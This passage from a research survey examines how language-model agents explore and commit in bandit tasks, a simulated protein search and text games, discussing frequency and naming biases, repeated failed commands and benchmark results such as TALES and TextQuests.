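The most detailed test of 2026 models is *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), in which agents in a simulated laboratory search 160,000 protein variants, each written as a string of four letters, for the best one. An agent has 15 rounds with four measurements each. Every measurement returns the variant's true value plus noise of about 7%. At the end, the agent names one variant and is scored on that variant's true value. Only 7% of the variants work. If an agent orders one of the others, the simulator rejects the order and prompts the agent for a replacement. The agent loses the measurement if three replacements in a row also fail.

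This resembles a bandit in which only the final choice counts. The agent must divide its 60 measurements between new candidates and repeat measurements of promising ones. Karim and Keon compared the models with fixed rules, including a guessing rule that tries single-letter changes to its best candidate and repeats a set number of measurements per round. They chose that number afterwards to suit each set of candidates, an advantage the models did not have. The table shows the share of measurements that went to candidates the agent had already ordered, and the true value of its final pick, for an artificial set of candidates and real data on the protein GB1 with disguised names. The best possible value is 8.76 in both.

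| Agent | Repeats, artificial | Final pick | Repeats, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 committed early in much the same way as the older models had in bandits. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 different candidates in 60 measurements, and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. Noise was not the reason, because these models still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when Karim and Keon made every reading exact and repeats gave no new information. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still repeated measurements most of the time with reasoning switched on.

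Karim and Keon gave the three models a running summary of their measurements, much like the one in GPT-4's only successful prompt, and it changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Describing how the good candidates cluster did no better. Giving the models a list of ten untried candidates cut repeats sharply in all three, and on GB1 it raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. The models had been repeating measurements because they ran out of new candidates to name after the simulator rejected most of their suggestions. A bandit prompt lists every arm, so such a shortage can't explain the failures in bandits. It is more likely to matter in text games and other tasks where the agent has to think of its own actions.

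GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to a sensible division. On GB1, its average pick was better than the guessing rule's, but the difference is within the margin of error. On the artificial candidates, it repeated slightly more than the fixed rules did, and its picks were slightly worse.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake. It explored about as widely as the guessing rule, then often chose a candidate because of one lucky measurement. In 78% of its runs on the artificial candidates, it had measured its final pick only once, although it sometimes reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens before placing an order. Karim and Keon replayed these runs using the last four measurements to check the model's top candidates, which at best recovered about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one. By then it had dozens of candidates with one measurement each, far too many to check in a single round.

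## What draws the model to a particular option

A language model may settle on an arm because it has the highest average reward so far, because it takes up most of the history, because its name sounds promising or because the prompt lists it first. In an ordinary run these influences overlap. For example, if the model tries the first arm on the list, gets a reward and tries it again, that arm soon has both the highest average and the most entries. To separate the influences, researchers have written artificial histories, swapped the names of the arms and given every arm the same reward.

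### The best of the arms tried so far

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the action coverage of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The arms were buttons named after colours, with normally distributed rewards. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds, with the raw history in its prompt.

With ten arms and a chain of thought, the 2B model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%, or two or three arms. With twenty arms, even the largest models tried only 45%. Picking at random for 50 rounds would cover more than 99% of ten arms and 92% of twenty. Coverage stopped rising after about ten rounds, and it stayed flat when Schmied and colleagues ran the 2B and 27B models for 100 rounds.

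Gemma 2 stopped trying new arms before it had tried them all, then chose the best of the few it knew. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, but it explores less than the greedy strategy, which tries every arm once. At 65% coverage, the model may never try the best of ten arms in up to a third of runs. The immediate cause is the very high probability that all three sizes give an arm once it has given a reward. Regret fell at every size when the harness forced a trial of every arm at the start, so the models could use data on all the arms but did not collect it.

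The 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% of ten arms and 60% of twenty when the arms were named with numbers instead of colours. This may be because a model can go through numbered arms in order, though Schmied and colleagues did not test this.

### The arm that fills the history

Schmied and colleagues used constructed histories to test whether the model favours the arm with the highest reward or the one chosen most often. They recorded between two and ten rounds of random choices among ten arms, then repeated the last action up to 100 times. For each history, they computed the probability the model gave each arm. Five colours with five starting histories each required 25,000 passes through the model.

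A choice was labelled "frequent" if the arm appeared most often in the history, "greedy" if it had the best reward record among the arms tried, and "other" if it was neither. An arm that met both of the first two conditions was labelled "greedy", so a "frequent" choice always means that the model passed over an arm with a better record.

The 2B model made the frequent choice 96% of the time. Even with ten repetitions or fewer, it did so 70% of the time, and its action entropy fell as repetitions increased. The 27B model made the frequent choice only 14% of the time and mostly made the greedy choice instead. Its action entropy rose with repetition.

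UCB would give neither answer, because it would pick an arm that hasn't been tried. On average, about eight of the ten arms are still untried after two random rounds, and three or four after ten. The 27B result is evidence that a larger model responds to the rewards in its history, but not that it explores.

An agent that settles on an arm after ten rounds soon produces a history with dozens of repetitions, so such a history is less artificial than it may look. Frequency bias then makes it hard for the agent to switch, because the arm's share of the history grows every round, whatever its reward. Earlier research found a similar "copycat bias" in small models trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from training on existing text or from limited ability. Language models' tendency to repeat recent tokens may also contribute.

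Frequency bias might explain GPT-4's results with the basic prompt. That explanation looks weaker if the bias mostly disappears in Gemma 2 by 27 billion parameters, although GPT-4 is a different model.

### Calculating one choice and making another

A model might fail to explore because it doesn't know how. Schmied and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the index of every arm and act on the result. They gave it up to 2,048 tokens per decision, eight times the usual allowance, and ran it on 64 bandits for 50 rounds each. They left out the smaller models, which struggled with the calculation.

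The scoring had two parts. For "knowing", they recalculated the true indices from the history and counted the model's calculation as correct if it put the same arm on top, even if the numbers were off. For "doing", they counted a choice as optimal if it was the arm with the highest true index, and as greedy if it was only the highest among the arms already tried. Their results cover every decision:

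| Calculation | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper gives two figures for greedy choices after a correct calculation, 64% in the introduction and 58% in the body. The 58% is a share of all decisions, because the table's six entries add up to 100%, though the body describes it as a share of correct calculations. Correct calculations account for 90.3% of decisions, so greedy choices followed 64% of them (58.1/90.3). Elsewhere the paper puts correct calculations at 87% and 89%, slightly below the table's total, but the difference hardly affects the result.

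The finding is narrower than it sounds because of how greedy and optimal choices are defined. The formula divides by an arm's number of trials, so an untried arm has an infinite index, and trying it is the optimal choice. Once the model has tried every arm, the greedy and optimal choices are the same, and Schmied and colleagues count them as optimal. Every greedy choice in the table is therefore a round in which the model picked an arm it had already tried while another was still untried. In those rounds, "knowing" took little arithmetic, since the model only had to identify a button missing from the history. The rounds of a run are also not independent, since a model that leaves the same button untried for 40 rounds adds 40 greedy choices.

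Schmied and colleagues (2025) printed a model's full reply in the first version of their paper. The model had tried the blue button four times and the green button seven times. It calculated indices of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, although both should have been about 1.6, and correctly gave every other button an infinite index. It then named green as the highest. It wrote that the untried buttons had priority, but that green's index was "high enough to warrant another try". The error was already present in the reasoning before the model gave its final answer.

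Stronger prompts made little difference when Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 to put untried actions first and explained that an infinite index is strictly better than any other. The model still failed to try each arm once. In the peer-choice experiment of Choi and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B never locked in when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. That task had only two options, so after one trial of each the model only had to compare two ordinary numbers, which may explain the seemingly conflicting results.

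### The name of the arm

The algorithms in a bandit study don't see what the arms are called, but a language model does. Austin and colleagues varied the names while keeping the payoffs fixed. Their bandits had three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and lasted ten rounds. They used four kinds of label:

- random six-character strings, such as "f4tjo5";
- adjectives with a positive, neutral or negative tone, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful";
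- explicit ranks, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward";
- names that call for knowledge of the world, such as a flannel shirt or a tank top for a customer in a cold climate.

In the helpful version, the best arm had the most promising name. In the misleading version, the best and worst arms swapped names. The researchers shuffled the order of the arms in every run so that no name would benefit from its position. They used three stories: a plain bandit, a farmer choosing fields and a shop recommending clothes. They based the prompt on the one that had worked for GPT-4.

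The table gives regret in the clothing story without noise. Regret is 0 if the model always picks the best arm and 1 if it always picks the worst. UCB scores 0.15 because it tries each arm once.

| Labels | Qwen3-32B, helpful / misleading | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| World knowledge | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
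| Adjectives | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Meaningful names made Qwen explore less, but only affected which arm OLMo committed to. Qwen tried all three arms in every run when they had random names, but only 1.2 or 1.3 on average when the names were ranks. OLMo committed early with or without meaningful names. With random strings as names in the clothing story, it tried an average of only 1.2 arms, and its regret of 0.47 was close to the 0.5 expected from picking one arm at random and staying with it.

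A model that believes a false label never collects the evidence against it. With swapped ranks in the clothing story, OLMo picked the worst arm in every round of all ten runs. Believing the label is not unreasonable at first, because "Highest Reward" is a claim about the payoff and the standard prompt contained no warning that it might be false.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried all three arms under most labels. It did worst with clothing, where the names called for real-world knowledge. In one run with misleading labels and a cold climate, the flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and a midweight T-shirt 50, while the untried tank top would have given 75. In its reasoning, the model dismissed the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold, which would probably be right in a real shop. In the next round it returned to the flannel shirt, on the grounds that the shirt's true average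 might be higher than two trials suggested. This was a sound argument for exploration, but the model should have applied it to the tank top.

The comparison between models is limited because each condition had only ten runs, and because Austin and colleagues capped reasoning at 150 tokens for Qwen and OLMo but not for Gemini. Gemini's resistance to misleading names may therefore come from its longer reasoning.

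### Rewards below zero

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every mean reward, giving arms with means of −25, −50 and −75. This left the gaps between the arms, and the regret from each choice, unchanged, but the models explored much more. In the clothing story with random strings, OLMo explored 2.8 arms, up from 1.2. With swapped ranks, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. With misleading clothing names, Gemini's regret fell from 0.56 to 0.27.

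To separate the effect of the reward's sign from that of its size, the researchers made the model choose the arm with the most promising name first and varied that arm's reward from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They ran each setting 20 times and recorded how often the model switched arms on the next turn. OLMo and Qwen switched far more often when the reward was negative, but Gemini did so only with the clothing names. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

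Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against the scale they expect from their training text, where rewards are usually positive, so a negative number looks like a failure. The results also fit a simpler rule, in which the model chooses greedily and treats an untried arm as worth zero. Such a model would stay with an arm that gives a reward of 25, because the untried arms look worse, but after a reward of −25 it would work through all the untried arms because they look better. Engineers deliberately use this effect, called "optimistic initial values", to make greedy algorithms explore.

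The prompt may have encouraged such a rule because it listed an observed mean for every arm, including untried ones. If the entry for an untried arm was 0, the model only had to pick the largest number in the list. Either way, the additional exploration doesn't require any sense of which arms are uncertain. Most bandit studies of language models use rewards of 0 and 1, which never make an untried arm look better than a known one under this rule.

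### The arm named first

If two arms pay equally well, any lasting preference between them must come from something other than their quality. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 a choice between Planet X and Planet Y, each of which paid with probability 0.25. They ran 200 games of 100 rounds (20,000 choices) per condition, at four decoding settings. The models saw the raw history and could reply with only one token, so they had no room to reason.

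On the first round, the models almost always chose planet X, which the prompt named first. They then stayed with one planet for most of the game. Wang and colleagues call a run stubborn if one planet gets at least 80% of the choices. At temperature 0, 97% of DeepSeek's runs, 95% of Gemini's and 90% of GPT-4.1's were stubborn. The models switched after only 3% to 9% of their losses. People in an earlier study divided their choices almost evenly on average, with much less variation between individuals.

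Wang and colleagues conclude that the models amplify the order of the options into a stubborn preference. Their data support the stubbornness better than the role of order. If the models usually settled on the first-named planet, X would have received most of the choices overall. Gemini chose X 61% of the time at temperature 0, a clear but moderate preference. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 showed no average preference between the planets beyond the margin of error. Order strongly affected the first choice, but early wins and losses seem to have had more influence on which planet the models ended up favoring.

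The design also can't separate the effect of a planet's position from the effect of its name, because the first planet was always X. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) avoided this problem by assigning random letters to the slot machines in each run and listing the available machines in a new order every round, so a preference for the first position could not consistently favor one machine.

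In a second condition, planet X paid with probability 0.75 and planet Y with probability 0.25. At temperature 0, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds, and Gemini collected 74.2 rewards, compared with the 75 expected from always choosing X. The models' rigidity lost them almost no reward because the planet they tried first was also the better one. If Y had been the better planet, the experiment could have shown how often the models commit to the wrong one. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tests models on payoffs that change during the run, where rigidity does more harm, and again finds that they adapt rigidly.

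To explain the behaviour, Wang and colleagues fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of learning from psychology. It keeps an estimated value V for each arm, starting at 0, and after each reward r it moves the chosen arm's value part of the way towards r:

V ← V + A(r − V).

It then turns the difference between the two values into a probability of choosing each arm:

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(X) − V(Y)])).

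The learning rate A, between 0 and 1, determines how far one result shifts the estimate. The inverse temperature β determines how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it always takes the arm with the higher value. β describes the agent's behaviour and is separate from the decoding temperature.

The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal payoffs, and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. The inverse temperature was almost exactly 5 in nearly every condition. Wang and colleagues interpret these values as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice, which would turn a chance early outcome into a lasting preference.

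But 5 was the highest β the fit allowed, and it is too low to produce the observed behavior. Suppose X has a value of 0.25, its true average with rewards coded as 0 and 1, and Y is still at 0. With β = 5, the formula gives X a probability of 0.78, so the simulated agent would choose Y in more than one round out of five. The language models switched far less often. Either the true β is well above 5, or the formula omits something, such as a tendency to repeat the previous choice regardless of its reward.

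Wang and colleagues first describe the ceiling as genuine determinism, but later acknowledge that the formula may be wrong and propose adding a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Such a tendency would also affect the estimated learning rates. An agent that repeats choices out of habit will stay on an arm through a series of losses, and a formula without habit can fit that behavior only with a low learning rate. The low learning rates may therefore reflect something closer to frequency bias than to slow learning.

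Order effects may matter less for newer models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) presented options in random order to language models and people. When participants chose independently, most of the models showed little position bias, less than the people did. But in a group whose members see one another's recommendations, even a slight bias could lead everyone to converge on whichever option was at the top of the list early on.

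### How the influences change with model size

Frequency bias declines most clearly with model size, although the drop from 96% to 14% comes from a single model family. Schmied and colleagues repeated only the coverage test on other families, where the benefit of size was uneven. With ten arms, Gemma 2 did no better at 27B than at 9B. Llama 3's coverage was highest at 70B, but still only 65% of twenty arms. Qwen2.5 never exceeded 35% of twenty arms, and with ten arms its 7B model covered ten percentage points more than its 14B model. At every size, coverage levelled off within the 50 rounds.

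Larger models can also explore arms with meaningless names better while remaining just as sensitive to meaningful ones. Austin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B tried only 1.6 of three randomly named arms on average, while the 14B and 32B models tried all three. But with swapped ranks, the 32B model had higher regret than the 14B model in the plain bandit (0.79 against 0.49) and the clothing story (0.90 against 0.75), and the same regret in the farm story. Ten runs per condition are too few to establish that the larger model is more easily misled, but the results give no sign that the effect shrinks with model size.

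Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also became less resistant to misleading ranks as the task grew. In the plain bandit, its regret rose from 0.27 with three arms to 0.60 with five, and it tried an average of only 2.7 of the five. It is harder to tell how the gap between calculating the indices and choosing by them depends on model size, because Schmied and colleagues measured it only in Gemma 2 27B. The smaller Gemma 2 models could not calculate the indices reliably, so within this family the gap could be measured only in a model large enough to get them roughly right.

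## Repeated commands and loops in text games

In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023), Tsai, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT play Zork I, a 1980 game about collecting treasure in an underground empire. ChatGPT did about as well as earlier programs written for such games, but it did not build a picture of the game's world from playing and could not work out what to aim for next. The best current models finish nearly all of the simpler text games but still repeat failed commands in harder ones.

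### 122 games and a three-sentence prompt

The largest set of records comes from TALES, whose latest version tests models on 122 games. Of these, 106 belong to the four families described earlier (TextWorld, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Jericho), and 16 come from TextWorldExpress, a faster reimplementation of TextWorld. Cui and colleagues ran 76 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and almost all of them played every game five times. With some additional runs, this produced 47,022 recorded games.

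Cui and colleagues give the model a three-sentence prompt with instructions to finish the game with the highest score, reply with one short phrase, and try "help" when stuck. The prompt doesn't include a map, a list of valid commands, or advice on strategy. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allows it, so random sampling can't interrupt a loop.

Not all the games require exploration. Nine of the TextWorldExpress games are versions of Simon Says, in which the model earns points by repeating the commands the game gives it. These games test whether a model can follow instructions over a long run, and scores on them correlate at 0.79 with scores on the whole suite.

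### Telling a loop from a retry

The detector in TALES flags only word-for-word repetition that continues despite errors or other repeated feedback. It flags an agent that keeps alternating between two useless commands, but does not flag a single retry, such as trying a locked door again after finding the key.

For a smaller sample of 28 games, Cui and colleagues labelled every faulty command by hand. They counted a retry as a failure if the agent had already tried the command in nearly the same state and had received negative feedback. If the state had changed significantly, they counted the retry only if the parser could not understand the command, because events in the game do not add words to the parser's vocabulary.

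One of their examples is harder to judge. When Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray" in Zork I, the game replied that enough praying might bring an answer. That reply is a reason to try again a few times, but the model prayed for 36 steps. Repetition can also be reasonable when outcomes are random, as in Zork's sword fights, where an attack that misses once may succeed the next time.

The automatic counts include only the most obvious repetition. They exclude an agent that keeps rephrasing an idea that won't work, or one that keeps revisiting rooms without triggering an error or repeating an exact cycle.

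### Failures by model and environment

The published averages count these repetitions together with a second kind of failure, in which the agent refers to something that isn't there, such as an object it left in another room. Some averages exceed 100 even though games last at most 100 commands, so one command can evidently count more than once. The table shows selected models, with scores out of 100. The overall score also includes TextWorldExpress.

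| Model | Failures per game | Overall | Jericho | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.4 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.5 | 63.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| o3, medium effort | 9.5 | 58.7 | 15.7 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 11.2 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 76.5 | 83.3 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 40.6 | 5.6 | 61.4 | 56.7 | 83.6 |
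| Gemma 4 31B | 132.6 | 35.1 | 6.9 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.1 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 57.1 | 20.0 | 80.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.6 | 15.5 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 127.6 | 11.7 | 0.7 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 27.7 |

The median configuration had 32 failures per game. The ten highest-ranked models averaged between 4.4 and 9.5 failures per game over all games, and between 7.7 and 11.6 in Jericho. In the hand-labelled sample, Claude 3.5 Haiku ignored feedback about 25 times per game, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did so twice.

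The best models now score almost the same on the computer-generated games, but no model reached 25 points in Jericho within 100 commands. GPT-6 Astra came closest with 24.9, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 20.0. The command limit accounts for part of the shortfall, because even an agent following a known solution, or walkthrough, would have only 58.2 points after 100 commands.

Cui and colleagues also compared five strong models without reasoning and five configurations with it on Jericho.

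| Jericho, 100 commands | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Commands that drew a parser error | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Games with a repeating cycle of adjacent actions | 52.4% | 51.2% |
| Games in which the score rose during the last 25 commands | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| First-time commands that led to a new state without an error | 65.8% | 76.5% |

About half of the games in each group contained a cycle. The reasoning models differed mainly late in the game, when they tried more productive new commands and were more likely to score again. The reasoning group also contains newer models, so not all of this difference is due to reasoning.

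### What happens after 100 commands

Seven models played once more with a limit of 300 commands. Gains in Jericho ranged from almost nothing to 16.4%. The models that had repeated failed commands most often in the other games tended to gain least (a rank correlation of −0.82). Referring to absent objects was a weaker predictor, at −0.39. The best predictor was whether the game's text was still varied towards the end of a model's first 100 commands. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but they suggest that a higher limit helps agents that are still exploring and does little for those that are already stuck.

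In an earlier test, three of the strongest models of the time played Zork I for 1,000 commands. OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.3% of the points after 100 commands to 20.9% after 1,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15.3% with reasoning and 16.9% without, although the version without reasoning got stuck typing "quit" after step 479. A walkthrough earns 29.1% in its first 100 commands.

The newest models make much better use of extra time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played all 54 Jericho games five times each, with 500 commands per run, at maximum reasoning effort. They could not save or undo. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 24.9 to 66.9 points, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 20.0 to 57.0. In Zork I, GPT-6 Astra averaged 85.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 100.

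GPT-6 Astra still trailed the walkthrough by about 30 points at every stage. In 29 of the 54 games, none of its five runs reached the maximum score. A walkthrough reaches it within 500 commands in 21 of those 29, so the command limit does not explain most of these failures.

### Remembered walkthroughs

These scores overstate how well the models explore, because players have published solutions to many Jericho games. A summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on the first step of Zork I included "I know the classic walkthrough". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a grue, a monster from Zork that had not yet appeared in its game's text. An agent that remembers the next correct command does not have to discover it, so a low number of repeated failures may partly reflect memory.

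Recall is only part of the explanation, because older models also knew parts of these solutions but often fell into a loop after a death or another unexpected event. According to Cui and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra more often recovers and follows the solution to the end. Its knowledge, or its ability to use that knowledge, also varies between games. It scored only 10.0 in Sorcerer and 11.7 in Spellbreaker, two games from the publisher of Zork I, although a walkthrough completes both within 500 commands.

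To see GPT-6 Astra play a less familiar game, Cui and colleagues gave it Break-In, which is less documented, and switched off the hints. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At step 177, the model connected a red hat to a rooster's red comb. It put the hat on at step 217, and the cockerel let it in at step 231. The model made a real discovery here, but one puzzle cannot show how often it does so.

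*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) varied how much the agent knew. It used 25 games from Infocom, the publisher of Zork, with a limit of 500 commands, and let the agent return to any earlier point. It measured the share of essential milestones the agent reached. In one version of the test, the prompt included Infocom's official hint booklets, which give graded and often cryptic clues instead of a full solution.

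| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |

These models date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's results on Jericho suggest that newer ones would do better. The transcripts are still useful because they show that as the history grew, sometimes beyond 100,000 tokens, the models increasingly repeated earlier actions instead of forming new plans. Some walked in circles or wrongly treated objects as already picked up. In the game Wishbringer, most models failed to get back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions recorded in their history.

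Most of the stronger models made roughly twice as much progress with hints, even though the hints made the prompt longer. A long history alone therefore does not explain why they got stuck without hints, when they often failed to come up with anything else to try.

### Loops with every legal action listed

In Karim and Keon's protein search, listing untried candidates sharply reduced repetition, so text-game agents may also repeat themselves because they run out of ideas for commands. In a September 2026 test reported in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues removed that difficulty by giving models a list of the legal actions at every step. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, writes no text and instead returns a probability for each option. The researchers obtained comparable probabilities from two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma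 4 E4B, by giving each action a one-token code and reading the model's probabilities for those codes. Reasoning was off, and the harness always carried out the most probable action.

The models played 134 ALFWorld games, 90 TextWorld games and 250 missions in BabyAI-Text, where the agent moves around a grid that the game describes in words. A step counted as a repeat if its action and the resulting observation both matched those of either of the two preceding steps. This definition includes an agent that alternates between two actions, but not one that repeats a longer cycle.

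| Player | ALFWorld: solved | Repeats | TextWorld: solved | Repeats | BabyAI-Text: solved | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 35% | 45% | 42% | 41% | 21% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 27% | 51% | 16% | 17% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7% | 54% | 12% | 55% | 5% | 91% |
| Reference program | 90% | 2% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In 21 of its ALFWorld games, Jev carried out the same action with the same result at least ten times in a row, and once 46 times in a game of 50 steps. The request contained the full history, including every previous repetition.

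BabyAI-Text produced the highest repeat rates. The observation stayed the same on 82% of Jev's steps, 87% of Qwen's and 95% of Gemma's. Jev usually walked into an object or a wall and then tried to go forward again. Jev chose the same action as the reference program 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, but only 7% of the time from the seventh step on, which is less often than random choice would.

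Part of this repetition comes from the harness. In BabyAI-Text, each request contained only the last three observations and the two actions between them. Once an agent had walked into the same wall twice, the next request was identical to the previous one, so an agent that always took the most probable action could not break the loop. Only 2,497 of Jev's 21,764 steps required a new request. The ALFWorld loops are better evidence of a fault in the model, because the history and step count changed every time.

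In BabyAI-Text, the probabilities that the open models assigned to their chosen actions did not indicate whether those actions were correct. Jev's probabilities averaged 0.56 for correct actions and 0.55 for wrong ones. The calibration errors that Deußer and colleagues report imply that Qwen assigned its chosen actions an average probability of about 0.63 and Gemma about 0.85, although they agreed with the reference program on only 6% and 2% of steps, respectively.

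For Gemma, this is direct evidence of high-confidence loops. If it sampled its actions from these probabilities, it would pick the same one about six times out of seven. Jev, with an average of 0.55, would pick a different action almost half the time. But these averages cover all steps, so the probability within a particular loop may be higher or lower.

Deußer and colleagues also added a published set of instructions to the BabyAI-Text prompt, including a warning not to repeat an action when the observation stays the same. Jev's repeat rate fell from 74% to 63%, but 94% of its forward moves still ran into an obstacle.

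Repetition was the right strategy in another of their tests, FrozenLake. The game is a grid of slippery ice with holes, where a player can slip to either side when moving. Pushing against a wall can be the best move because none of its possible results lands the player in a hole, so a careful player may do it repeatedly. The optimal policy took 61 steps on average and reached the goal 75% of the time. Jev took nine steps and succeeded 13% of the time, because it headed towards the goal in all but two of its 4,354 moves. A rule that penalised every repeated move would make an agent worse at this game.

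### How often models escape

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, measured how often models recover after revisiting a page. Their agents have 30 steps to get from one Wikipedia page to another, choosing from at most 50 links at each step. The prompt lists all pages visited so far. The best model, Gemini 3.1, solved 96% of the easy games and 29% of the hard ones, in which the shortest route takes seven or eight steps.

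Here, a game contains a loop if the agent visits any page more than once. Some loops are reasonable, since returning to a well-connected page to try a different link can help. However, agents solved few of the hard games in which they looped. Gemini 3 looped in 86% of hard games and solved 10% of those. It solved all of the hard games in which it did not loop.

Ziomek and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 loops in 92% of hard games and solves 1% of the games in which it loops. At those rates, it could solve at most 9% of hard games, but their main results put its success rate at 18%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the figures for Gemini are safer to rely on.

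Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning in 18 games played by each model and found loops in about two thirds of them. In nearly all of the games with loops, the model wrote that it had been to the page before, but then often kept alternating between neighbouring pages until it ran out of steps.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave 18 systems recorded situations, asked for the next action in each, and separately asked factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. On a set of ALFWorld situations, Jev correctly identified whether it had already visited a place 99.7% of the time.

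The histories in this test came from scripted players, including one that issued invalid commands, so they did not contain the long loops that models produce. The test still makes it unlikely that Jev loops mainly because it cannot read its history. Jev's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points when Li and colleagues added the relevant facts to the ALFWorld request, and by 16 points when they stated the next sub-goal, such as taking the object to the microwave.

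### Do loops cause the low scores?

A command that cannot succeed uses up part of the budget, so loops must do some harm. In TALES, models' rankings by score and by failure rate are closely related, with a correlation of 0.87. But the same weaknesses may cause models both to loop more and to score lower, and some models do not fit the pattern. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same overall score, although Gemma had four times as many failures. Llama 4 Maverick had about as few failures as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored less than a third as much.

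The relationship looks even stronger in LLM-WikiRace. Across models, each additional percentage point of games with a loop goes with a success rate about one point lower. Much of this follows from the rules, because a successful game ends as soon as the agent reaches the target, while a failed one lasts all 30 steps and offers many more chances to revisit a page. An agent can fail without a loop only by visiting a new page at every step. Loops do contribute to failure, but they are also a result of the longer games that failure brings.

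Comparing one model with and without reasoning avoids some of these problems. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures in TALES fell from 15.7 to 11.2 per game, but its overall score rose only from 52.1 to 52.5, and its score in Jericho fell slightly.

These failures probably have little direct effect on the strongest models' scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 failures in its first 100 commands in Jericho, and between commands 100 and 500 it gained about 0.1 points per command. At that rate, replacing all seven failures with ordinary commands would add less than one point, and the model trails the walkthrough by 33. This estimate leaves out unproductive commands that the detector does not count.

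Loops hurt Jev far more, but they do not fully explain its failures either. Even if all of Jev's repeated commands in ALFWorld came in games it failed to solve, those games would still contain about 24 other commands on average, more than the 21 the reference program needed for a whole game. Jev often used those other commands poorly. In tasks that required heating, cooling or cleaning an object, it got the right object to the right appliance in only 36 of 75 games.

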